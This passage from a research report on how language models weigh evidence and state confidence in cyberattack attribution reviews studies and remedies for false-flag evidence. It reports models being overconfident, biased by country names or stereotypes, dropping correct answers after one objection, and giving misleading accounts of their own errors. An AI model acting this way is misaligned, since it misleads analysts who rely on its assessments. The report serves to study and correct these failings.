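The correct weight is 64 tosses. The models treated a full list as worth 20 to 53 tosses and a summary as worth 9 to 151, depending on the model and the wording of the question. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest.

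The researchers also compared lists and summaries that had produced the same estimate. In five of the six models they ran on their own computers, the same 16 tosses then moved one estimate 1.6 to 2.5 times as far as the other. The estimate from the list moved further in some cases, and the estimate from the summary in others.

Li and colleagues propose that models estimate the weight of the evidence afresh each time from the text in their context, rather than keeping a count. In support of this, three of the models gave the 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 67 when they reasoned first and wrote down the totals. If a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong total.

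In another test, the researchers altered the internal activity of two small models so that they gave the estimate they would have given after seeing a different list. Showing the models sixteen new tosses removed most of this change, while an irrelevant passage of the same length left it in place. But the change lasted in Qwen3.8-27B, so the explanation may not fit every model.

The problem persists in at least one commercial model. GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 55% to 73% of the weight of the full list, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon both gave weights near 64.

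Only part of this applies to attribution. A coin's bias is a rate, and each toss gives more information about it. But an attacker's identity is a single fact, so an independent clue should change the odds by the same factor however much evidence came before. The amount of earlier evidence does matter when estimating the planting probability, which is also a rate. One more planted stamp should noticeably raise an estimate based on 3 planted stamps in 10 past attacks, but hardly change one based on 300 in 1,000.

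### Counting documents instead of sources

Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, tested whether a text has more influence when it is split into several documents. They ran 104,402 trials on six small open models. In the main experiment, four of the models read 160 words, all from one source, that supported one answer to a disputed question. The words appeared as either one record or four. The researchers measured the supported answer's share of the total probability the model gave to two complete answers.

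Splitting the text into four records raised that share by 10 to 33 percentage points, although the words and their order stayed the same. Merging text from four separate sources into one record lowered the share by 9 to 32 points.

Part of this effect came from the extra headings and labels. In a stricter version, every prompt had the same headings and length, and only the placement of the text differed. The share still changed in the expected direction in all 16 comparisons, but by 1 to 13 points. Four of those results could have been chance.

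In a further experiment, which resembled a coordinated campaign, the researchers rewrote one advertising brief for an invented product in four styles. Presenting these as four records instead of one raised the product's share by 10 to 27 points in three models and lowered it by 4 points in Mistral-7B. The order of the records also had large effects, so the size of these changes may depend heavily on the layout.

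This is similar to three vendors describing one forged stamp and a search tool retrieving all three articles. However, Liu and colleagues did not ask the models how confident they were, and when the probability of a written answer changes, stated confidence may not change by the same amount. The models were also small, with at most about 14 billion parameters.

### A misleading resemblance

A clue can also mislead a model because it fits a stereotype. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) analysed 3,225 responses from six models asked to match three handwritten exam answers about happiness to their writers, who were 17, 28 and 45. The youngest had written the most formal and cautious answer.

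| Model | Correct without extra context | Average confidence | Correlation between confidence and correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 0.02 |

Guessing would give 33% accuracy. Three models were more confident when they were wrong, and two others showed no detectable relationship between stated confidence and correctness. Even for Claude Fable 5, the relationship was weak. With only three texts, though, these correlations mainly show whether a model was surer about the texts it got wrong, and they are weak evidence of how well its confidence predicts correctness on other tasks.

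Added context could raise or lower the models' accuracy. Telling them that writers may adapt their style to their readers raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 63% to 84%, but made no detectable difference to the accuracy of the three weakest models. Mentioning that the answers came from a community-college biology exam lowered Claude Fable 5's accuracy from 94% to 69%.

The students' case partly resembles a false flag, because analysts also infer authors from language and style, and a striking match can point to the wrong one. But unlike the students, who were not trying to deceive anyone, an impostor would deliberately choose the most misleading style.

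The study also shows why a tester should not simply ask a model what went wrong. When Lee revealed the correct answers, DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotypes in 68 of 114 explanations, far more often than any other model. It was also the least accurate and most confident model.

### Hard and easy questions

Planted evidence makes attribution harder, and models tend to be overconfident on hard questions of any kind. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on six sets of questions. Average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%, but the gap depended strongly on how hard the questions were.

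In one particularly well-controlled set, the models guessed the age at which a person would die, given only the person's sex and an age the person had already reached. They also stated the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculated the real probabilities from American life tables.

For a margin of one year, the models' average stated confidence was 34%, but the real probability was 10%. For a margin of 20 years, their average stated confidence was 81%, and the real probability was 92%. Stated confidence rose by 46 points when it should have risen by 82, and the ratio of the two, the evidence sensitivity, was 0.56.

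For the five models marketed as reasoning models, overconfidence rose by only 0.17 points for each point of added difficulty, compared with 0.73 points for the others. These figures correspond to sensitivities of roughly 0.8 and 0.3. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues) found that three older models were even less sensitive to difficulty than people are.

Noise in a model's confidence could produce this pattern even if the model had no tendency to sound sure. If confidence is a noisy estimate of the chance of being right, it will stay too close to its average, so it will be too high for hard questions and too low for easy ones. Nazzal's results with balanced and strong evidence fit this explanation.

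It should apply well to attribution, and it makes the results of any false-flag test harder to interpret, because a model that is overconfident about planted clues may have no special difficulty with deception. A tester can check this with the two earlier clues that both support a probability of 0.46, one rare but sometimes planted and the other common. If the model is equally overconfident about both, planting is not the cause.

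### First answers and later contradictions

Investigations produce new evidence over months, so a model may have to revise an attribution it has already made. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. The researchers then gave each model advice from a fictional second model, along with a made-up accuracy for that adviser, and let the first model change its answer. Models could see their first answer in only half the trials.

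The main results are for Gemma 3 12B, a small open model. It changed its answer in 13% of trials when its first answer was visible and in 33% when it was hidden. Showing the model its own answer, which added no new information, made it 21 points more confident than it should have been. The researchers measured confidence from token probabilities rather than by asking the model to state it.

The model also overreacted to disagreement. If it is 80% sure of an answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall to (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or 63%. With the first answer hidden, opposing advice changed confidence on average 2.58 times as much as it should have. In this example, that would lower confidence to 37%, and the model would change its answer. Supporting advice had almost exactly the right effect.

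Models could therefore defend an early attribution too strongly in one conversation and abandon a sound one after a single objection in another. Testers can avoid both problems by starting a new conversation for each version of a case. But many analysts will add evidence to an existing conversation, so testers should test that too.

### Bias about countries

A model may also suspect certain countries from the start, which can make it overconfident even if it updates correctly on every clue. Suppose the background evidence supports a 30% probability that a suspect is responsible, but the model starts at 50% because of the suspect's nationality. A clue with a likelihood ratio of 5.5 should raise the probability to 70%, but the model, updating correctly from 50%, would reach 85%.

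In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked four models to rate, from 0 to 100, two international policies that would create a shared customs system and a system for reporting cyber incidents, respectively. For each policy, the texts differed only in who supported it. The table shows the average ratings when the models gave no explanation.

| Model | United States | European Union | China | Russia |
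|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81 | 79 | 67 | 63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72 | 72 | 55 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85 | 83 | 50 | 36 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 85 | 84 | 85 | 81 |

Asking for a short explanation changed some of the ratings. DeepSeek's fell to 62 for China and 48 for Russia, while Gemini's rose to 69 and 52. A tester who asks for reasons may therefore measure a different bias from one who asks only for a number.

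Chupilkin did not test cyberattacks. A model that dislikes a policy supported by Russia won't necessarily blame Russia for an intrusion.

Older evidence points to a similar bias in judgements about history. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh et al., 2025) gave four models opposing national accounts of historical events. In disputes between the United States and China, GPT-4o mini chose the American account in 81% of answers. When the researchers swapped the country labels on the two accounts, the model rejected both in 43% of answers, up from none. Asking it to be unbiased made almost no difference.

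### Does training cause overconfidence?

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further by rewarding answers that people or automatic graders prefer. If graders prefer confident answers, this training could teach the model to overstate its confidence. The model would also have no incentive to report doubt if a correct answer earned the same reward at 60% confidence as at 99%.

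Michael and colleagues raised the possibility that training contributes to overconfidence but did not test it. According to Lee, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), three reward-based methods produced overconfidence, while training on example answers tended to produce good calibration. Zhang and colleagues found a larger gap between confidence and accuracy in instruction-tuned models, which is also consistent with an effect of training.

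However, some recent models are underconfident. *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* (Schwarz, 2026) describes forecasting systems, including one using Claude Opus 4.6, that were too cautious, and suggests that training against overconfidence may have contributed. In Lee's experiment, Claude Fable 5 was also much less confident than its accuracy justified. The gap between confidence and accuracy was 60 points for GPT-4o but 1 point for GPT-5.6 Sol, which the same company released about two years later.

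Reward-based training can probably raise or lower a model's confidence, depending on what developers reward. It explains the general level of confidence better than it explains why confidence changes so little with the evidence. A model that learned to add 15 percentage points to every estimate would be overconfident, but its confidence would still follow the evidence until it neared 100%. Kumaran's finding that stated confidence partly reflects a model's willingness to commit to an answer may explain more of this weak response to evidence, though it doesn't show that training caused it.

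### What each control can isolate

Each control below changes one thing and leaves the rest of the case alone.

| Control | Possible cause | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask in a separate conversation whether someone could have forged the clue | The model notices the weakness but doesn't use it | It says yes, but its probability ignores the risk |
| Base the planting risk on 10 or 1,000 past attacks, then add one more planted clue | The model loses track of the amount of evidence | Its estimate of the risk moves equally far in both cases |
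| Present the same words as one document and as four | It counts documents instead of sources | Its probability rises with four documents |
| Add a striking resemblance and state that it is equally common among all suspects | It relies on a stereotype | Its probability for the group rises |
| Compare a clue that may be planted with a common one that supports the same probability | It has particular difficulty with deception | It is more overconfident about the clue that may be planted |
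| Add evidence after the model's first answer, with that answer visible or hidden | It clings to its first answer | It changes its probability less when the answer is visible |
| Swap the countries and keep the stated attack rates | It is biased about countries | Its probability changes with the name |
| Test an open model before and after reward-based training | Training raises its confidence | The later version is more overconfident on the same cases |

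A single result can have more than one cause. For example, a model whose answer never changes may be failing to use the evidence or giving too much weight to its first answer, so testers need to combine several controls to tell these causes apart.

### Where the experiments disagree

The experimental results differ most on conflicting evidence. GPT-4.1 nano showed no extra reaction to it, Gemma 3 12B overreacted, and Qwen3.8-27B did not account for which of two conflicting sources was more reliable. The way the conflict was presented may explain some of these differences. Nazzal mixed contrary clues into one case description, while Kumaran and colleagues presented disagreement as new advice in a later message. The models Qian tested, which often accepted a false sentence inserted into a threat report, also gave a single contradiction too much influence.

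Results on repetition also differ. Splitting or copying text had large effects on the small models that Liu and colleagues tested. But in *What Counts as Evidence?*, repeating a report shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by only 2 points and having another speaker pass it on shifted them by 6, while a report based on a separate observation shifted them by 59. Qwen3.5-27B is larger than the models Liu and colleagues tested, and its prompts showed where each report came from, which theirs did not. Threat reports often leave their sources unclear, so models may do worse on them than Qwen3.5-27B did in this test.

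It is also unclear how much newer or larger models help. Reasoning models' confidence tracked the difficulty of the life-expectancy questions far better than other models' did, but larger models did no better than smaller ones in the coin experiment. GPT-6 Sol always followed the more reliable observer, but it gave too little weight to a summary of coin tosses compared with the full list.

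## Ways to bring confidence back in line with the evidence

If a model's stated confidence doesn't change with the evidence, a user can change the model's instructions, correct the confidence figures afterwards, retrain the model, or limit what people do with its answers. Most users will start with the instructions because changing them takes almost no effort.

### Asking for rival suspects

One obvious approach is to prompt the model to carry out an Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. The method uses a table with a column for each suspect and a row for each piece of evidence. The analyst rates how credible and relevant each piece is, then how consistent it is with each suspect being responsible. Supporting evidence usually scores zero, and the suspect with the least evidence against it ranks first.

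Intelligence agencies have promoted the method for years, but experiments on people have mostly found no benefit. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 university-educated Canadians six invented cases. The participants used a background check and two informants graded on the Admiralty scale to judge whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist. Those who used the method were no more consistent than those who worked without it. When two cases differed only in surface details, their answers differed by 22 points on average, compared with 18 in the other group, a difference of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05). They still gave evidence they considered equally likely to be true or false about a third as much weight as conclusive evidence.

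That study measured consistency because its cases had no right answers. Karvetski and Mandel also review an earlier experiment in which intelligence analysts who used the method were slightly less accurate than those who didn't. *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) reports another experiment, which compared the method with one based on Bayes' theorem. People using the competing-hypotheses table tended to rate two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent, and making the overlap more obvious strengthened this tendency. An analyst who does this with two clues from the same forged file will count them as separate pieces of evidence.

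The ferry case shows another weakness. Suppose that, according to the text, other attackers plant Amber Kiln's build stamp in 30% of their attacks. The stamp is consistent with both Amber Kiln and an impostor, so it scores zero for each, and the analyst may drop it as uninformative. But Amber Kiln leaves it about twice as often as others, which should raise the probability that Amber Kiln was responsible from 30% to 46%. The table also has no place for the starting probabilities. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) point out that the method departs from Bayes' theorem when the starting probabilities are far from equal, as they are here.

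For language models, the closest evidence comes from Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Action*. They built 988 cases from finished research papers and expert reports, including reports on computer outages and industrial accidents, and removed the conclusions. They then asked 15 models for hypotheses worth investigating. In one condition, the models could choose from 12 analytic techniques, including the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. Another model then compared the results in pairs. Access to the techniques raised Kimi K2.5's rating by 88 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by almost 60, on a scale where about 365 points separated the best and worst models. Whether a model gained had little to do with how good it was without the techniques. The techniques did harm partly by narrowing the list of hypotheses, which would be especially damaging in attribution if it removed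 the hypothesis that an impostor carried out the attack.

Zhong and colleagues scored the quality of hypotheses, so their results do not show whether the method makes a model's confidence more accurate. A better prompt for that purpose would replace "consistent" with frequencies:

> List every plausible suspect, including an unknown attacker and someone imitating the main suspect. Give each a starting probability. For each clue, estimate how often each suspect would leave it. Treat clues that a single forgery could explain as one clue. Then give final probabilities that add up to 100%.

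The prompt should be worded neutrally. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested 14 leading models and found that those most likely to reach the right conclusion under neutral instructions were often the ones that shifted most when a prompt pushed them in one direction. The paper did not test attribution, but a warning such as "beware of false flags" also pushes a model in one direction, and it could lower the model's confidence in genuine clues as much as in planted ones.

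### Counting each source once

Another common instruction is to count each source only once, however many reports repeat it. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tests whether this brings models closer to the right probability.

A program generated 2,976 small worlds, each with a yes-or-no fact and two sources. Each source produced three reports, each with a 65% chance of being correct. The researchers varied the correlation between errors in the same source's reports, using values of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 1. The prompt included all these numbers, so every world had an exact answer.

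If the starting probability is 50%, three agreeing reports from one source support a probability of 86% when their errors are independent. This falls to 74% at a correlation of 0.3, 69% at 0.6 and 65% at 1, where the second and third reports add nothing. The instruction to models was to use only the earliest report from each source, which gives 65% at every correlation, so it is correct only when the reports are fully dependent.

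Four models gave an answer for every world, both with and without the instruction. The table shows their typical error in percentage points, calculated as the square root of the average squared distance from the exact answer.

| Model | Answers that matched the rule, independent reports | Error without → with the rule, independent reports | Error without → with the rule, fully dependent reports |
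|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 744 of 744 | Under 1 → 21 | 0 → 0 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 744 of 744 | 0 → 21 | 0 → 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 727 of 744 | 12 → 21 | 18 → 3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 165 of 744 | 28 → 25 | No clear change |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol gave almost perfect answers without the instruction. They followed it exactly, which made their answers much worse when the reports were independent. GPT-6 Luna mostly failed to follow the instruction but improved slightly, apparently because it had tended to repeat the starting probability and the instruction moved some of its answers in the right direction. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level, so the instruction improved its answers when the reports were closely related and worsened them when they were not.

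A test of whether a model obeys an instruction can therefore give the opposite ranking from a test of whether the instruction helps. Shao and colleagues recommend running the same cases with and without the instruction on the model that will use it and comparing the Brier scores. This also works on real cases if the tester knows who was responsible. The user should adopt the instruction only if the improvement is clearly larger than chance would explain and worth the extra cost, and should repeat the test after any change to the model or prompt. The whole experiment cost between $0.43 and $80 per model.

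The researchers also tried a gentler note, which said that copies add nothing, that different reports from one source may add something, and that the model should avoid giving those reports too much or too little weight. The note did almost no harm to any of the four models, but it helped much less than the strict rule in the cases where the strict rule worked. Simply grouping the reports by source made little difference.

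These worlds are much tidier than threat reports, which rarely state how their errors are related. In a smaller follow-up, the researchers described the dependence between errors in words but withheld the exact figures. Claude Opus 5.5 then matched the exact answer in only 319 of 998 worlds and GPT-6.1-Sol in 435, down from all 998 for both. Some of that drop was unavoidable, because the exact answer depended on the withheld figures.

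In attribution, the instruction should refer to observations, because one publisher may report several. Suppose one company reports both the private-key signature and the payment records in the first version of the ferry case. The two clues are independent and together support 99% for Amber Kiln. A model that counts the company once would keep only one clue and answer 93% or 81%. Keeping the earliest report also favors whoever publishes first, which an attacker could exploit by planting an article.

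### Recalibrating the numbers

If a model is regularly overconfident, a user can correct its stated confidence without changing the model. To do this, called recalibration, the user compares the model's past confidence with its past accuracy and fits a curve that converts confidence into expected accuracy. For example, if answers given at 90% confidence were right 70% of the time, the user reads 90% as 70%.

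*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* tests Platt scaling, a standard form of recalibration that fits a curve with two adjustable numbers. In the test, the open model Kimi K2.6 judged whether it had enough information to diagnose emergency patients. Recalibration took very little work and cut the model's Brier score from 0.219 to 0.124, a large improvement. Its AUROC stayed at 0.686 because the curve changes the confidence scores but keeps their order, so a case wrongly ranked above another stays there.

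This is why recalibration cannot repair a model that gives the same number whatever the evidence. For several versions of one incident, the error has two parts:

**average squared error = (average confidence − average supported probability)² + variance of the error across versions**

Recalibration can remove the first part of the error. If a model always gives the same confidence, the second part equals the variance of the supported probability, and changing the model's fixed confidence can't reduce it. The earlier model answered 0.71 when the evidence supported 0.96, 0.70 and 0.46. Any recalibration curve replaces 0.71 with a single new number, and even the best curve leaves a typical error of 20 percentage points.

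The other model in that example answered 0.95, 0.92 and 0.90, which is at least the right order. A correction curve could spread these answers out to about 0.96, 0.66 and 0.46, but it would turn every one-point change in stated confidence into a ten-point change. Xia and colleagues found that rewording the confidence question moved answers by almost nine points, so the corrected numbers would mostly reflect the wording.

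A correction also works only for the model and the kind of case it was based on. With the same prompt, one Qwen model was overconfident on all three question sets in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, while a larger Qwen model was underconfident on all of them. In attribution, a correction based on old cases with few false flags would leave the model too confident once false flags became common. Users will struggle to find enough past cases in which the culprit is certain.

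### Training on varying evidence

If a model's confidence hardly changes with the evidence, training is the more direct remedy. Ordinary fine-tuning does not always improve calibration. Mezzi and colleagues found that it made GPT-4o's calibration worse for attackers' names. In October 2026, *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* introduced SuffiCE (Sufficiency Confidence Estimation), a method that trains the confidence itself.

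1. Take a problem with a known answer and prepare several versions that show different parts of the evidence.
2. Have the model answer each version ten times, and record how often it is right.
3. Show a copy of the model each version and ask it to choose between answering now and seeking more information. Its confidence is the probability it gives to answering now.
4. Train the copy until this probability matches the success rate from step 2.

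The researchers tested four open models on emergency admissions, medical exam cases and questions that require three linked facts from Wikipedia. Each training set had only 140 to 200 problems, which they turned into 728 to 1,500 versions. Training cut the Brier score by 20% to 60% compared with the untrained model, and by 5% to 28% compared with Platt scaling.

Confidence also followed the evidence more closely. Across versions of the same problem, the correlation between changes in confidence and changes in the success rate was 0.25 to 0.45 before training and 0.39 to 0.72 afterwards, depending on the model and the questions. A copy trained only on complete evidence did worse, so the variation in evidence was an important part of the method.

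In some of the Wikipedia questions, each fact is needed to find the next, so the first two are useless without the third. Given only the first two facts, one model was right 6% of the time, but its confidence was 71% before training and 16% after. An attribution file can be incomplete in the same way if it contains pages of accurate detail about the malware but nothing about who operated it.

One limit of SuffiCE for attribution is that its experiments withheld evidence but never planted false evidence. A model trained only on cases with genuine clues may learn that a striking match is enough to name an attacker, which would make it more confident when the match is forged.

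A model's success rate on a single case is also a poor training target for its confidence. In the ferry version, where the evidence supports a 46% probability that Amber Kiln was responsible, a model that always names Amber Kiln has a success rate of 100% if the group did it and 0% if someone else did. Its success rate averages 46% only over many cases with equally strong evidence, which a program can generate by drawing the culprit at random. Alternatively, the tester could train the model directly on the supported probability.

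Training on one kind of case may not carry over to another. One model trained on the exam cases ranked the emergency cases better, but its Brier score on them worsened from 0.124 to 0.167. Its confidence had adjusted to the lower success rate on the exam cases, so it was too low on the emergency cases. For the same reason, a model trained on cases that are half false flags could overestimate the chance that an ordinary attack is a false flag.

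Most users cannot retrain a commercial model in this way, but they may be able to train a smaller open model to predict when it will succeed. A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters learned to predict Kimi K2.6's success as accurately as Kimi K2.6 itself could after the same training.

### Capping the label

A program can also enforce the earlier rule for low, moderate and high confidence. The model lists the independent lines of evidence and what an impostor would need to fake each one, and the program works out the highest label the rule allows. If the only evidence is a build stamp that anyone could copy, the program limits the report to low confidence, however confident the model's wording is.

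The cap works only if the list is accurate. If a model describes a copied stamp as hard to forge, or lists one template as two lines of evidence, the program will allow a label that is too high. Meng and colleagues reported fewer errors after adding a similar rule to the prompt, but they also filtered the documents.

Capping the confidence label doesn't change the probability, so a report could still give 92% with low confidence. The program should send this combination back for recalculation rather than drop the number and keep only the label, because three labels make a very coarse scale. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, by Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, lists finer response scales among the methods that improve forecasts.

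### When to name a culprit

A user can also leave the model's confidence as it is and require a minimum probability before naming anyone. The right minimum depends on what is at stake. Let G be the gain from naming the right attacker, L the loss from naming the wrong one, and p the probability that the name is right. Naming the attacker is then worth, on average:

**pG − (1 − p)L**

If staying silent is worth zero, naming someone is worthwhile only when this is positive, which means:

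**p > L / (L + G)**

In a public accusation, naming the wrong suspect might do nine times as much harm (L) as naming the right one does good (G). Since L = 9G, the threshold for naming a suspect is a probability of 9 / 10, or 0.9. Suppose a model states 0.92 when the evidence supports 0.70. At 0.92, naming the suspect would bring an average gain of 0.2G, but at 0.70 it brings an average loss of 2G.

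| Loss from a wrong name | Threshold | Model states 0.92 | Evidence supports 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = G | 0.50 | Name | Name |
| L = 4G | 0.80 | Name | Do not name |
| L = 9G | 0.90 | Name | Do not name |
| L = 19G | 0.95 | Do not name | Do not name |

Overconfidence changes the decision only when the threshold for acting falls between the model's stated probability and the one the evidence supports. It matters little when a defender is choosing which group's methods to look for first, because a wrong guess does little harm. The threshold can also settle a decision when the probability is uncertain. In the version of the ferry example where the risk of planted evidence is unknown, the evidence supports anything from 0.55 to 0.81, which is too low for an accusation that requires 0.9.

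Not naming a suspect can also do harm, for example if the attacker is free to strike again. If that harm is D, the threshold falls to (L − D) / (L + G). With L = 9G and D = 3G, the threshold is 0.6, so naming the suspect at 0.70 becomes the better choice.

Excessive caution also leaves users worse off. Suppose again that L = 9G and that staying silent brings no gain or loss. If the evidence supports a probability of 0.96 but the model gives 0.71, the user stays silent and misses an average gain of 0.6G. This is less than the average loss of 2G from naming a suspect at 0.70, but strong cases may be more common than weak ones. If there are more than about 3.3 strong cases for every weak one, never naming anyone does worse than always naming the leading suspect.

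The user or a program should apply the confidence threshold for abstaining, because models rarely abstain on their own. How much abstaining helps depends on how good the confidence figures are. On the medical exam cases in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, the half of the answers with the highest confidence was 65% accurate before training and 74% accurate after it.

Users should apply the threshold to each claim separately. In the Polish case, an analyst could be sure enough to name Russia but not to choose between Static Tundra and Sandworm.

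### Human review

The last safeguard is a person who reads the assessment before anyone acts on it. This helps only if the reader can tell when the model is too confident, and the evidence on whether readers can do this is mostly indirect.

People do discount what they read. In Karvetski and Mandel's experiment, participants gave an average probability of only 83% to a "completely credible" claim from a "completely reliable" informant. They were even more cautious when they combined several pieces of evidence. By their own interpretation of the grades, the evidence should have moved them an average of 33 points away from 50%, but it moved them only 13 points after the researchers rescaled each pair of answers to add up to 100%.

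This caution would offset some of a model's overconfidence, but participants applied it to strong evidence as well as weak. If a reader subtracts 22 points from every figure, a stated 0.92 correctly becomes 0.70 when the clue may have been planted, but a well-supported 0.95 also falls to 0.73. A reader who sees only the number cannot tell these cases apart. The participants were judging informants, and might have reacted differently to a fluent report from a language model.

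People do not always catch a model's mistakes in time, and some practitioners told SANS that AI guidance had misled them. Reviewers can also make the same mistakes as the model, as people did when they double-counted two correlated clues.

Reviewers therefore need to see how the argument fits together. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that maps an argument as separate parts, including the claim, the evidence, the assumption that links them and possible objections. In the ferry case, the claim is that Amber Kiln carried out the attack, and the evidence is the build stamp. The assumption is that other attackers rarely leave this stamp, and the objection is that anyone who read the published report could copy the stamp. A language model can propose changes to the map, but they take effect only when a person accepts them.

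Vink and colleagues evaluated the system with four experts, from consulting, product development, law and immunology. Four people are too few to show whether such maps help reviewers notice overconfidence, but the layout would at least make a missing assumption harder to overlook.

The reviewer should read the evidence and write down a probability before seeing the model's. If the two probabilities fall on opposite sides of the threshold, the reviewer and a colleague should find out which clue accounts for the difference. This takes time, so an organisation may want to review only some assessments. It should choose those where a wrong attribution could do the most harm. Reviewing only the answers the model seems unsure about would miss consistent mistakes like those in Qian's study.
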